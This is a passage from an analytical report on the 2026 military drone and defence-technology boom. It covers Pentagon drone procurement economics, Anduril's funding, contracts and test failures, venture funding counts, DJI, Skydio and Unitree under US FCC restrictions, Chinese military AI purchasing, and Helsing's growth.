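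It works much less well for parts makers, and the first round ran short of parts. Suppose a motor factory also costs $10 million and earns $10 on each motor. An attack drone with four motors brings it $40, so the factory needs orders for 250,000 drones to recover its cost. That is more than the whole Drone Dominance programme now plans to buy, and several motor makers would have to share the orders. The factory figures are invented, but parts earn far less per drone than finished aircraft, so their makers need many more orders before a new factory pays for itself.

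For those firms, a smaller yearly sum may be worth more than the large request. If the Senate's extra $3 billion became law and had a 90% chance of renewal each year, its expected total over ten years would be about $20 billion, compared with the $13.4 billion the April investor expected from the $53.6 billion. The 90% is a guess, and one bad budget year would lower it.

The appropriators have the better argument about parts, and the Pentagon has a fair one about getting assembly lines running quickly. Drone Dominance partly serves both aims, since it spends one-time money on a published schedule of repeated orders. But the schedule ends in about a year, and Congress has not provided the $53.6 billion that was supposed to follow it. Until it does, a motor maker would be safer counting on civil buyers as well, and American restrictions on foreign drones may bring it some.

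## Anduril and the venture capital boom in weapons

In May 2026 the California weapons company Anduril raised $5 billion in a round led by two venture capital firms, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. A month later, congressional committees considering the 2027 drone request approved a fifth of that amount for the Pentagon's drone office.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, started Anduril in 2017. It makes drones, radar and missile engines. Shone's *Anduril* (2026) lists the investor Peter Thiel and Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, among the company's backers.

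### Who pays to develop a weapon

The Pentagon has traditionally paid large contractors to design new weapons. Under a "cost-plus" contract, it repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Anduril instead develops many of its products with investors' money, then offers the finished machines at a fixed price.

Suppose a small uncrewed jet costs $100 million to develop, and a cost-plus contract adds a fixed fee of $8 million. If development costs $150 million instead, the Pentagon pays $158 million and the contractor still earns its fee. A company that pays for development itself earns nothing until it sells aircraft. If it makes $500,000 on each one, it has to sell 200 to recover $100 million, or 300 if development costs $150 million. An order for 1,000 would bring in $500 million, so by the rule from the drone factory example, an investor should fund the $100 million jet if the chance of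 that order is above 20%. If the Air Force buys nothing, investors, rather than taxpayers, lose the $100 million.

Anduril therefore has a strong reason to finish quickly and to build things that several customers might want, but also a reason to sell products before they work well. Cost-plus contracts suit weapons that no fund would pay to develop, such as a nuclear submarine with one possible buyer.

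The two models overlap more than this example suggests. Established contractors have long sold weapons at fixed prices (Fortune, 2026), and Anduril now takes government money for development too. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and its rival General Atomics contracts for collaborative combat aircraft, the drones that will fly alongside piloted fighters. The contracts cover engineering and manufacturing development as well as production (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*). The government will also own about 40% of a shipyard that Anduril plans to build near Baltimore to make submarine components (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*).

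### Lattice and the machines it connects

Most of Anduril's machines run on or connect to Lattice, software that combines data from many sensors and sends targets to weapons. If a hostile drone approaches an army base, for example, a radar might detect a small object, a microphone might pick up the sound of a motor, and a camera might film a dark shape. Lattice merges the three signals into one track, classifies the object as probably a drone and not a bird, and sends its position to a jammer or gun within range.

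Parks Hughes, who runs Anduril's air defence business, told reporters that the hard part of countering a drone is detecting, tracking and identifying it, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026). Anduril also advertises its Lattice software as working faster than people can decide, and that speed makes human supervision harder.

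Anduril publishes a software kit that lets other companies connect their sensors and weapons to Lattice. At an Army exercise in spring 2026, firms that had never used Lattice connected to it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026).

In June the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin, one of the largest American weapons makers, to build the shared data layer of its new command network. Anduril says no single company should control the whole network. But if every radar and drone in an army corps connects through Anduril's Lattice software, the Army would have to reconnect them all to replace it. That would make later orders more likely, and probably explains part of what investors are willing to pay.

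Anduril's best-known machines include:

- Altius, a winged drone that can scout or attack as a loitering munition
- Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter for reconnaissance
- Dive-LD, a three-ton underwater drone that can stay at sea for weeks
- FQ-44, also called Fury, the uncrewed jet in the June contract

Anduril is building a factory called Arsenal-1 near Columbus, Ohio, to mass-produce drones and loitering munitions. It would cover 5 million square feet, or about 65 football pitches. Anduril said it would spend the $5 billion from its Series H funding round on manufacturing capacity, research and development, and infrastructure (Chomsky, *Anduril raises $5 billion in Series H funding round*).

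Few of Anduril's products have civil buyers so far. Its Seabed Sentry, an undersea sensor, could also survey the sea floor for companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). In October Anduril and the chipmaker Qualcomm announced a line of laptops for government, military and other customers, according to Harper's *Anduril expanding into laptop manufacturing in partnership with Qualcomm* (2026).

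### What investors paid

JBizNews' *Anduril Climbs To $61 Billion Valuation After Massive Thrive, a16z-Backed Round* puts Anduril's 2021 value at $4.7 billion. The company's value has since risen about nineteenfold.

| Date | Event | Amount | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Funding round | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $5 billion | $61 billion |
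| July 2026 | Talks about a further round | Undecided | About $100 billion |
| October 2026 | Share sale by employees | Up to $1.3 billion | About $90 billion |

The July talks included an unusual condition that might have required investors to commit in advance to a second round at a higher price, possibly tied to financial targets for Anduril, according to Jeans and Wang (2026) in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*. Anduril said it had made no decision.

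The October sale brought the company no money, because current and former employees were selling shares they already owned. It covered at most 1.4% of the company. The $90 billion valuation therefore applies the price of those shares to the whole company, and nobody knows what price a much larger sale would fetch.

Anduril's revenue doubled in 2025 to $2.2 billion, so a $90 billion valuation is about 41 times its annual sales. Lockheed, valued at $130 billion in July, sells more than $70 billion a year, so its valuation is less than two times its sales. If investors eventually valued Anduril at five times its sales, which would still be generous for a weapons company, it would need annual sales of $18 billion to be worth $90 billion. Sales would have to double about three more times, and the investors who bought in October would only break even. That $18 billion is also a third of the $54.6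 billion request that Congress has yet to approve.

### The $20 billion Army contract

The U.S. Army (2026) described $20 billion as the maximum potential value of Anduril's March 2026 contract, "not an obligated amount", although many news reports gave the impression that the company had won the full sum. The contract runs for five years, with an option for five more.

The Army's agreement with Anduril works as a price list. Federal buyers can order the company's products at prices and terms the Army has already negotiated, with discounts for volume. It resembles Ukraine's Brave1 Market, except that it has only one seller and units have no points to spend, so a unit that wants a drone still needs money in its budget. The agreement replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, so some of the $20 billion would have gone to Anduril anyway.

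Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026) quotes Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, telling reporters of the contract, "There's no money attached to it." The first order, for software to coordinate defences against drones, was worth $87 million, or 0.4% of the $20 billion ceiling. Even if buyers spent the full amount evenly over ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year, a little less than it already earned in 2025, so the contract alone can't justify the company's valuation.

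Other awards combine a high ceiling with a much smaller firm amount. In October the Army gave Anduril a five-year contract for its command network worth up to $1.8 billion, with $162.8 million for the base period (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Navy's contract for the Baltimore shipyard is worth up to $2.9 billion. A September delivery order for Army intelligence equipment was smaller but firmer, at $65 million (Singsit, 2026, *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware*).

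The Air Force has not disclosed the value of the June contracts for uncrewed jets. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) estimates $4.5 billion for 150 aircraft, or $30 million each, with an unspecified split between Anduril and General Atomics. The estimate relies on an early cost target, so the true price could be quite different.

The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 of these aircraft and has asked Congress for close to $1 billion to start buying them in fiscal 2027, according to GovConWire's *GA-ASI, Anduril Awarded Air Force CCA Production Contracts* (2026). At $30 million each, $1 billion buys about 33 aircraft, and buying 1,000 at that annual rate would take 30 years. Investors who count on the Air Force buying all 1,000 are also assuming much bigger budgets in later years.

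### Crashes, jamming and a drone in Iranian hands

In November 2025 Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures in Anduril's weapons. During an Air Force test in Florida, an aircraft released an Altius drone, which dived 8,000 feet to the ground. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes another test in which a second Altius spiralled down. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* lists other failures from that year. In May more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut themselves down after failing to follow instructions. In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the uncrewed jet before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

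Anduril wrote in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot", and called failures an unavoidable part of development. After one of its rocket motors exploded on a Mississippi test stand in June 2026, its chief operating officer argued that each failed test provides data for the next design. Nobody was hurt. However, according to *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026), the company confirmed the explosion only after the magazine WIRED asked about it, and insiders said the programme was already behind schedule.

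The reply is reasonable for prototypes. A company that spends its own money can afford to crash cheap drones early, and without similar records from rivals, a list of crashes can't show whether Anduril fails more often than they do. The reply is less convincing for products already in use. Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because they often lost contact under Russian jamming and missed their targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones hit many Russian targets. Britain's defence ministry reported that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them, according to DroneXL (2025), while Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets.

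Two later problems also arose in the field. At an Army trial of the command network in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, the hardware worked so poorly in the heat that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water, though the Army still judged the trial a success. In September Iran announced that it had captured a Dive-LD underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An American military spokesman said the drone, an older model, had broken down more than a day earlier and carried no classified sensors (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*).

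The failures have not noticeably slowed sales. On the day of the failed Florida demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million, as part of a contract for testing, training and support. Officials may accept crashes as normal at this stage, or they may have completed the paperwork before the test.

### Counting the boom

Anduril is the largest of many weapons companies that now attract venture capital. The Financial Times reported that PitchBook, which tracks venture deals, counted 175 defence deals worth $12.3 billion in 2026 by June, compared with 158 deals worth $9.95 billion in all of 2025. Another tracker, Crunchbase, counted $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with $1.6 billion in all of 2020.

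For 2025 alone, published totals range from under $10 billion to almost $50 billion:

| Count | 2025 total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $9.6 billion | Military, national security and law enforcement start-ups |
| PitchBook, as the Financial Times reported it | $9.95 billion | Probably only companies that sell mainly to armed forces |
| CB Insights | $17.9 billion | Its own list of defence companies, including dual-use ones |
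| PitchBook, broad count | $49.1 billion | Also start-ups whose main markets are civil |

The last two figures come from Ruitenberg (2026), in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*. PitchBook's two totals differ by a factor of five, apparently mainly because of dual-use companies. If a firm makes navigation software for delivery robots and also sells a little to the Army, the broad count may include everything it raises. The broad count is therefore a poor measure of investment in weapons, and it can rise because civil AI companies have raised more money. Still, funding grew rapidly in 2025 by every count.

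A few large rounds account for much of the total. Anduril's $5 billion round made up 41% of the $12.3 billion PitchBook counted. Shield AI, whose software lets drones fly without satellite navigation, raised $1.5 billion in March, according to CFi.CN's *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧* (2026). The two rounds made up about 53% of PitchBook's total, or 45% of Crunchbase's. Saronic, a Texas maker of uncrewed boats, also closed a large round in 2026, so the three companies' combined share is higher. It had raised $600 million at a $4 billion valuation a year earlier. Without Anduril and Shield AI, the average deal in PitchBook's count falls from $70 million to about $34 million.

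### How much of the money pays for AI

Companies rarely publish how they divide their spending between software and hardware, so any estimate is rough. Anduril put manufacturing first when describing the purpose of its May funding. The Air Force buys the uncrewed jet separately from the software that flies it, and six companies hold contracts for the software, so an aircraft maker may not be paying for all of its aircraft's AI. PitchBook's analyst expected companies to invest in factories and in the robots and software that run them. But software engineers are expensive, and Shield AI mainly sells autonomy.

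A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and two-fifths of the money pays for AI. By PitchBook's count for 2026, that is $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion. The rest pays for factories, motors, airframes, sales staff and other business expenses.

CB Insights counted $469.3 billion of start-up funding in 2025, of which $17.9 billion, or 3.8%, went to defence. If a fifth to two-fifths of the defence money paid for AI, military AI received roughly 1% of all start-up funding. If AI companies took about half of all start-up funding, military AI received between 1.5% and 3% of what investors put into AI start-ups. Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February 2026, more than Crunchbase counted for all defence start-ups in the first five months of the year. Large technology companies also spend heavily on AI out of their own profits, and including that spending would make the military share smaller.

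Weapons start-ups therefore can't be taking much capital away from civil AI, but they may still be taking engineers, as Goolsbee's work on research wages would predict. Anduril doubled its workforce in 2025, and people who can make a machine navigate without satellites or build cheap motors in large numbers are much scarcer than capital.

### Too much money, or lasting demand?

Venture funds eventually have to sell their shares, either on the stock market or to another company. Hardly any company could afford to buy Anduril, since Lockheed is worth only about 1.4 times as much. That leaves a stock market listing. The rocket company SpaceX, which also sells to the Pentagon, went public in June 2026, so a listing on this scale is possible. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, says the company is in no hurry to list, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn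 in May* (Dina, 2026). Until one of these weapons companies lists, investors mostly value them by what other private investors paid.

The Pentagon is among Anduril's largest customers, but its plans can change, as when it picked the Dive-LD for its Replicator programme and later replaced the programme. Reporters have asked whether Luckey's ties to the Trump administration help the company win contracts, and Schimpf has answered that it wins on merit. Even if he is right, a later administration might look at those contracts more critically. Anduril also has foreign customers, including the Dutch and British defence ministries, and Britain has picked it as one of four firms for its own "wingman" drone project.

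The case for lasting demand is that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have convinced many governments that they need cheap drones and defences against them. These governments have also begun to move beyond trials. Anduril says its uncrewed jet went from prototype award to production contract in 26 months, the fastest for a fighter aircraft in more than 50 years, according to COTS Journal's *Anduril Wins Production Contract for U.S. Air Force CCA Program* (2026). The company has an interest in making that comparison, but it did win the production contract.

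Demand will probably last, but the prices investors are paying may still be too high. Anduril's October investors could lose money even if armies buy drones steadily for twenty years, because the price they paid requires the company to grow about eightfold and keep its lead over rivals. The best evidence on this will be how much of the $20 billion ceiling turns into orders over the next two or three years.

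Yearly funding totals can be misleading, as India's military drone start-ups show. They raised $159.2 million in 2025, more than four times as much as the year before. In 2026 they had raised only $4.39 million by 5 October, a fall of 97%, according to Business Standard's *Drone startup funding slumps in 2026* (2026). Yet orders from the Indian armed forces had been coming in much faster since the conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. The founder of one of the larger start-ups said that companies were still absorbing the previous year's money and that no big firm needed to raise more.

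The same could happen in the United States. If Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic all raise no money in the same year, the American total could halve even if the Pentagon cancels nothing. The number of Indian deals also fell, from 27 to 11, which suggests that smaller firms found it harder to raise money too, or needed less of it.

Funding for Indian companies that also sell to civil customers was much steadier in 2026. It fell by more than a third to $56.8 million during the boom of 2025, but the companies had raised $48.2 million by 5 October 2026. At that pace they would finish the year slightly ahead of 2025.

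## DJI, Skydio and Unitree: consumer robots and the military

Hobbyists and filmmakers paid for much of the technology in today's small military drones. From 2013 the Chinese company DJI sold them cheap camera drones in huge numbers, and soldiers soon bought the same machines. American money has since drawn drone makers out of the consumer market and towards armies, police forces and large companies.

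### How a camera drone became cheap enough for war

A drone with four rotors is unstable, so a small computer has to read its tilt and adjust each motor hundreds of times a second. Such drones became cheap to build because smartphone makers had already driven down the price of tilt sensors, satellite receivers, cameras and batteries. Frank Wang founded DJI in Shenzhen in 2006 and at first sold flight controllers to hobbyists who built their own aircraft. In 2013 DJI released the Phantom, which came ready to fly, for $679. DJI made many of its own parts and was close to the rest of Shenzhen's electronics industry. Each price cut brought in more buyers and lowered the cost of the next model. The American firm 3D Robotics gave up consumer drones in 2016, and the camera maker GoPro in 2018.

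China now makes 70% to 90% of the drones used in America, depending on the use, and DJI has well over two-thirds of the personal and commercial market, according to NBC News' *Trump ban on new foreign drones could raise prices and shrink choices*.

A platoon could buy a DJI drone for about $2,000 and use it to see what was behind the next hill. By 2017, Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from such drones in Iraq and Syria. DJI responded with geofencing, software that checks the drone's satellite position against a list of forbidden zones and prevents takeoff inside them. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked the company to block Russian forces from using its products. DJI answered that it could not switch off individual drones, and that a geofence over Ukraine would ground Ukrainian drones as well. The following month it suspended sales in Russia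 and Ukraine.

None of this kept DJI drones off the battlefield. Volunteers and traders bought them elsewhere, and soldiers installed altered software that removed the limits. DJI could refuse a customer but had little control over resale.

The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in 2022. DJI sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing. He rejected the claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled DJI, but accepted that the company received state support and that its drones had substantial military uses, regardless of its own policies against such use. UHRP (2024), a Uyghur advocacy group, says that DJI has received investment from state-owned enterprises and has supplied Chinese public security agencies in Xinjiang.

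### Why Skydio stopped selling to hobbyists

Skydio, founded in California in 2014, tried to beat DJI on software. Its Skydio 2 drone, launched in 2019 at $999, used six cameras to build a 3D map of its surroundings, so it could follow a mountain biker through trees without a pilot. In August 2023 the company stopped selling to consumers. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said its business and government work had grown important enough to need the company's full attention.

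Prices help explain why Skydio moved from consumer drones to police and military ones. In October 2025 the police in Port Richey, Florida, paid $25,000 for each Skydio X10, DroneXL (2025) reported. That is as much revenue as 25 sales of the old consumer model, though the police drone costs more to make and support. Skydio also won an Army contract in 2022 for short-range scouting drones, worth up to $99.8 million over five years. The Army chose a rival, Red Cat, for the next round in 2024.

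Military demand helped to pull Skydio out of the consumer market, but competition from DJI was already pushing it out, and it would probably have left anyway. A company needs DJI's scale to compete with it below $1,500, and two better-known American brands had already failed to reach that scale. Government customers gave Skydio an alternative market, and investors put in another $170 million in November 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

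Skydio kept the civil uses that organisations pay for. Power companies use its drones to inspect lines and substations, and transport departments use them to look under bridges. Police forces keep some in rooftop docks, from which a drone can fly to the scene of an emergency call and send back video before an officer arrives. The software that once followed mountain bikers now keeps the drone from hitting a girder, so the hobby market paid for part of the current product, though Skydio no longer sells new drones to hobbyists.

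### Batteries, motors and magnets

In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that sold to the Pentagon. Skydio linked the sanctions to its sales to Taiwan's fire service. It lost its battery supplier, which Chinese officials could order to stop deliveries, and had to ration customers to one battery per drone until it found other suppliers.

Drone motors also depend on China, through the magnets inside them. In a drone motor, coils of wire switch on in turn and pull a ring of magnets round. Strong magnets let a small motor lift a heavy load, and the strongest contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Makers often add the scarcer metals dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence to sell dysprosium, terbium and magnets that contain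 them. China has also required licences for some drones and drone parts since 2023, and since 2024 it has barred exports of any civil drone for military use.

Russell Hedrick, a North Carolina farmer who founded the farm drone maker Revolution Drones, said in AgFunderNews' *Revolution Drones and Exedy Drones target US ag spray drone market* that American batteries cost about four times as much as Chinese ones. To use an American motor, he would have had to shrink his drones by 80%, so he planned to buy motors from South America. Scott Binder of Exedy Drones, a Michigan farm drone company that grew out of a car-parts maker, said that the car industry's battery suppliers had little interest in drones because the volumes were too small.

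American farms won't provide that volume of orders soon. Farmers and spraying firms bought about 3,700 spray drones in 2025, which at eight motors each is roughly 30,000 motors a year. The hypothetical factory in the Drone Dominance example needed orders for a million. Spray-drone motors are bigger and bring in more money each, but a parts industry still needs the consumer market, which DJI has.

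### American restrictions on foreign drones

Almost every drone contains a radio, so new models need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, before anyone can sell them in the United States. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence law that gave security agencies a year to review DJI and its Chinese rival Autel. If none did, the FCC would have to add both companies to its "Covered List" of equipment that it may not approve. No agency did the review, according to Covering Companies (2025). On 22 December 2025 the FCC went further and listed all foreign-made drones and critical drone parts.

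| Date | Measure | Effect on models already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | No approval for new models of foreign-made drones and critical parts | Sales may mostly continue |
| December 2025 | No buying or using Chinese drones in nearly all federally funded work | Bars their use in that work |
| 17 July 2026 | Proposal against nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG | Would end imports and sales |
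| 21 July 2026 | Proposal against seven kinds of foreign drone that the FCC calls "military-grade" | Would end imports and sales |
| 28 July 2026 | No approval for new models of foreign-made mobile robots | Sales may continue |

Neither of the July proposals would stop owners from flying the drones they already have. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a drone generally counts as foreign-made unless a firm manufactures it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The FCC has exempted toys, drones cleared for sale to the Pentagon and foreign models that the Pentagon approves individually.

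Officials' reasons, set out in an FCC fact sheet (2025), were that foreign drones could be used for attacks, spying or data theft, and that dependence on them weakens American drone makers. DJI has replied that no security agency specifically investigated its products. In a court case, it estimated that it could lose about $1.5 billion in 2026, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI* (2026), though a large figure helps its argument.

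The July proposal on "military-grade" drones worries civil users most. According to the FCC (2026), it covers drones with thermal cameras or lidar laser sensors, docking stations, sprayers, anything weighing 55 pounds or more, swarming drones and drones designed to carry military equipment. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, supports including thermal and lidar drones, arguing that their value to armies is clear even when makers sell them for search and rescue.

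That is true of most useful equipment. A thermal camera that finds a soldier in a wood at night also finds a lost child, and a surveyor needs lidar to map the ground beneath trees. Pilot Institute, a firm that trains drone pilots, analysed 3,824 public comments and found that 98.6% opposed the proposal, Commercial UAV News reported. People who fly these drones had the most reason to write in, so the figure is a poor guide to wider public opinion. Objections from organisations in other industries carry more weight. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports that electric utilities filed a joint objection with the oil and chemical industries, and that even Skydio, which would lose competitors, did not fully endorse the rule. It was still a proposal as of 1 December, according to Timm (2026), *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*.

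### What farmers, surveyors and fire services lost

American farmers had quickly come to rely on DJI. Drones sprayed 10.3 million acres in 2024 and 16.4 million in 2025, but sales of new spray drones fell 59%, from about 8,950 to 3,711. Sales fell because the customs service had been holding DJI shipments on suspicion of forced labour, which DJI denies. The FCC's rule came too late in the year to explain the drop.

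Farmers paid less for drone spraying that year. The average price fell from $21 an acre to $13, because thousands of operators had bought drones in 2024 and were competing for work. If those averages applied to every acre, operators took in about $215 million in both years, despite spraying 59% more acres in the second. Operators also bore the risk that their drones would become unusable. Hedrick said that an owner might end up with "a $35,000 paperweight" because parts for DJI's T50 had become hard to find.

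American makers nearly quadrupled their market share in 2025, but Eric Ringer, whose firm American Autonomy writes software for them, said that two other Chinese companies, XAG and EAVision, gained most from DJI's absence. This explains why the FCC then turned to XAG. Hedrick told ABC News in 2024 that American drones cost twice as much as DJI's and were not as good. By early 2026 his company had sold about 250 of its own drones.

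Florida barred its public agencies from using Chinese drones in 2023. The Broward County sheriff grounded 63 DJI drones worth $300,000, or about $4,800 each, and replaced them with three approved ones, DroneXL reported. Replacing all 63 at Port Richey's price would have cost nearly $1.6 million. The Skydio X10 is more capable than many of the drones it replaced, but with only three drones the sheriff's office can search fewer places at once.

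Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate* cites estimates that public safety agencies nationwide have about 25,000 DJI drones. Larger models are expensive whoever makes them. One sheriff's DJI kit in New Jersey cost $29,428, and an American rival to DJI's Matrice 400 cost twice as much as the Matrice, according to DroneXL's *Spray Drone Group Seeks FCC Carve-Out as Westborough Votes to Ban Pads*. The same article mentions a rescuer who credits drones with saving 25 to 30 lives and cutting searches from 4.5 hours to under one. He has an interest in keeping them. Even so, a rural fire department that can afford one DJI drone may well be unable to afford any American one.

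Surveyors have lost less so far, because the lidar drones they use are still on sale. They can't buy newer models unless the Pentagon exempts those models, and the July proposal would take the existing ones off sale too.

The benefits for American industry are harder to measure. The FCC said in July that more than $4 billion had gone to drone companies and related producers since December. Its chairman later spoke of $5 billion, but DroneXL found that this figure combined funding rounds with five-year pledges and a company's valuation. Some of the real investment would have come without the restrictions, since Drone Dominance was already placing orders.

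### Unitree and the promise not to arm robots

Legged robots are following the same path as camera drones. Boston Dynamics, which began with military money, sold its robot dog Spot for $74,500. Unitree, which Wang Xingxing founded in Hangzhou in 2016, sells its smaller Go2 from about $1,600. It also launched a humanoid robot, the G1, at about $16,000. Universities and hobbyists buy the robots to experiment with because they can write their own software for them.

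People can also mount weapons on consumer robots. At a Russian arms fair in August 2022, an exhibitor showed a robot dog, apparently a Unitree model, with a rocket launcher on its back. That October, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other companies promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They said they would review customers' planned uses where possible, and that they did not object to existing weapons that governments use for defence.

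The letter binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American firm that sells robot dogs to the military and had already shown one with a rifle, did not sign. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. In May 2024 Chinese troops on an exercise in Cambodia showed reporters a robot dog with an automatic rifle, which also looked like a Unitree product. A soldier steered it by remote control, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Unitree said that it does not sell to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the robot was a Unitree, since an army can buy a $1,600 robot from a shop. The larger armed "robot wolves" that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025 come from a state-owned arms maker.

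A pledge of this kind can stop a company's engineers from designing gun mounts, which probably slows the arming of robots a little. But armies can still get cheap, programmable robots, for the same reason that DJI's sales halt failed in Ukraine.

American officials have instead restricted Unitree's access to the American market. In July 2026 the FCC barred new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs, among other robots, but Unitree's main models already had approval and remain on sale. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports from Unitree's share prospectus that the American share of the company's revenue had already dropped from 19.5% to 13.3%. The rule may therefore hurt Unitree less than it hurts American robotics laboratories, which will miss out on the next generation of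 cheap machines.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Purchase records are better evidence of what the Chinese military takes from civil firms than television footage of robot dogs. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melcher and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined notices that the People's Liberation Army publishes when it buys equipment. It found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 records from 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8% were on American sanctions or export-control lists.

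*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and their research institutes were still the leading individual suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three-quarters were companies outside the traditional arms industry that reported no state ownership.

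Both studies leave out secret contracts, which probably go more often to the state arms groups. Counting contracts also gives a small software order the same weight as a large one. Even so, China's army buys widely from young civil companies, much as the Pentagon is trying to do with its open competitions and drone contests. This makes it hard for the US to keep listing companies one at a time, and may be one reason the FCC moved to whole categories of product.

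### Civil users pay unevenly

Inspection work has benefited most from the military's interest in small drones. Power companies can buy drones that fly close to structures on their own, and government orders help keep the supplier in business. Well-funded police forces have also benefited.

Hobbyists and small film-makers have lost the most choice, since no large American company makes a drone for them. The loss is easy to overlook because so far they can still buy DJI's older models. Volunteer rescue teams and rural fire departments could lose more than money if the July proposal becomes a rule. Farmers will be affected later, as the drones they bought in 2024 wear out.

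Civil users in China have lost little, because DJI and Unitree grew by selling to consumers and did not have to choose between those customers and an army.

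## Helsing and Europe's public money for dual-use technology

Helsing, a Munich company that began by writing software for other firms' weapons and now makes attack drones, is Europe's most valuable defence start-up. European venture investors long avoided such companies on ethical grounds. That reluctance has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and public funds now invest in military technology too. Even so, American investors provided about half of the venture money for European defence start-ups in 2026.

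### From software to attack drones

Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in 2021. In a 2023 statement, Helsing described its approach as "software-only". It wanted to improve existing weapons such as fighter jets, submarines and tanks, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), the law firm that advised its lead investor. In June 2023 the German government chose Helsing and the Swedish arms maker Saab to supply AI for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet. In August Helsing and its partners won a contract to provide the AI for the Future Combat Air System, a planned European fighter programme.

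Three years later Helsing was selling a strike drone, the HX-2, and battlefield software called Altra. According to Ruitenberg's *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe’s biggest defense-startup round* (2026), the company had also proposed an autonomous fighter jet, the CA-1. Helsing's software combines data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one picture, much as Anduril's Lattice does. According to Dina's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (2026), people stay in charge of the decisions that matter. That description could fit quite different weapons, including drones with terminal guidance.

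Helsing probably moved into drones for commercial reasons. Its Eurofighter software can earn money only on the jets that governments decide to upgrade, on a schedule Helsing doesn't control. A company that makes its own drone can sell thousands of them, but it also has to pay for factories and take responsibility if the drone crashes.

The company's value has risen quickly:

| Date | Raised | Value of the company |
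|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | €209 million | Less than €1.7 billion |
| July 2024 | €450 million | €5 billion (reported) |
| June 2025 | €600 million | €12 billion (reported) |
| July 2026 | About €1.6 billion ($1.8 billion) | About €16 billion ($18 billion) |

The 2023 value is inferred from SiliconANGLE's *Defense technology startup Helsing raises €450M at reported €5B valuation*, which reports that the company's valuation more than tripled by the next round.

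Helsing's valuation more than doubled between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, then rose by only about a third in the following thirteen months. Demand for the shares was still strong. Dina reports that the 2026 deal grew from $1.2 billion in May to $1.8 billion by the time it closed, at the same valuation. Helsing could presumably have charged more per share but sold more shares instead, perhaps because a valuation of $18 billion was already hard to justify.

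At five times annual sales, the generous multiple used earlier for Anduril, Helsing's valuation would require sales of about $3.6 billion a year. That is far more than Europe's innovation programmes could supply. The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research and development, committed $1.1 billion for 2025, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 25*. Helsing's valuation therefore depends on bulk orders from defence ministries.

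### A record year, mostly from a few deals

European defence start-ups raised $7.4 billion in 2026 by 20 September, compared with $1.5 billion by September 2025 and $2.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Dealroom, a data company which tracks venture funding. Dealroom expects the 2026 total to reach $10.5 billion by the end of December (Ruitenberg, 2026, *European defense startups to raise record $10.5 billion in 2026, Dealroom forecasts*).

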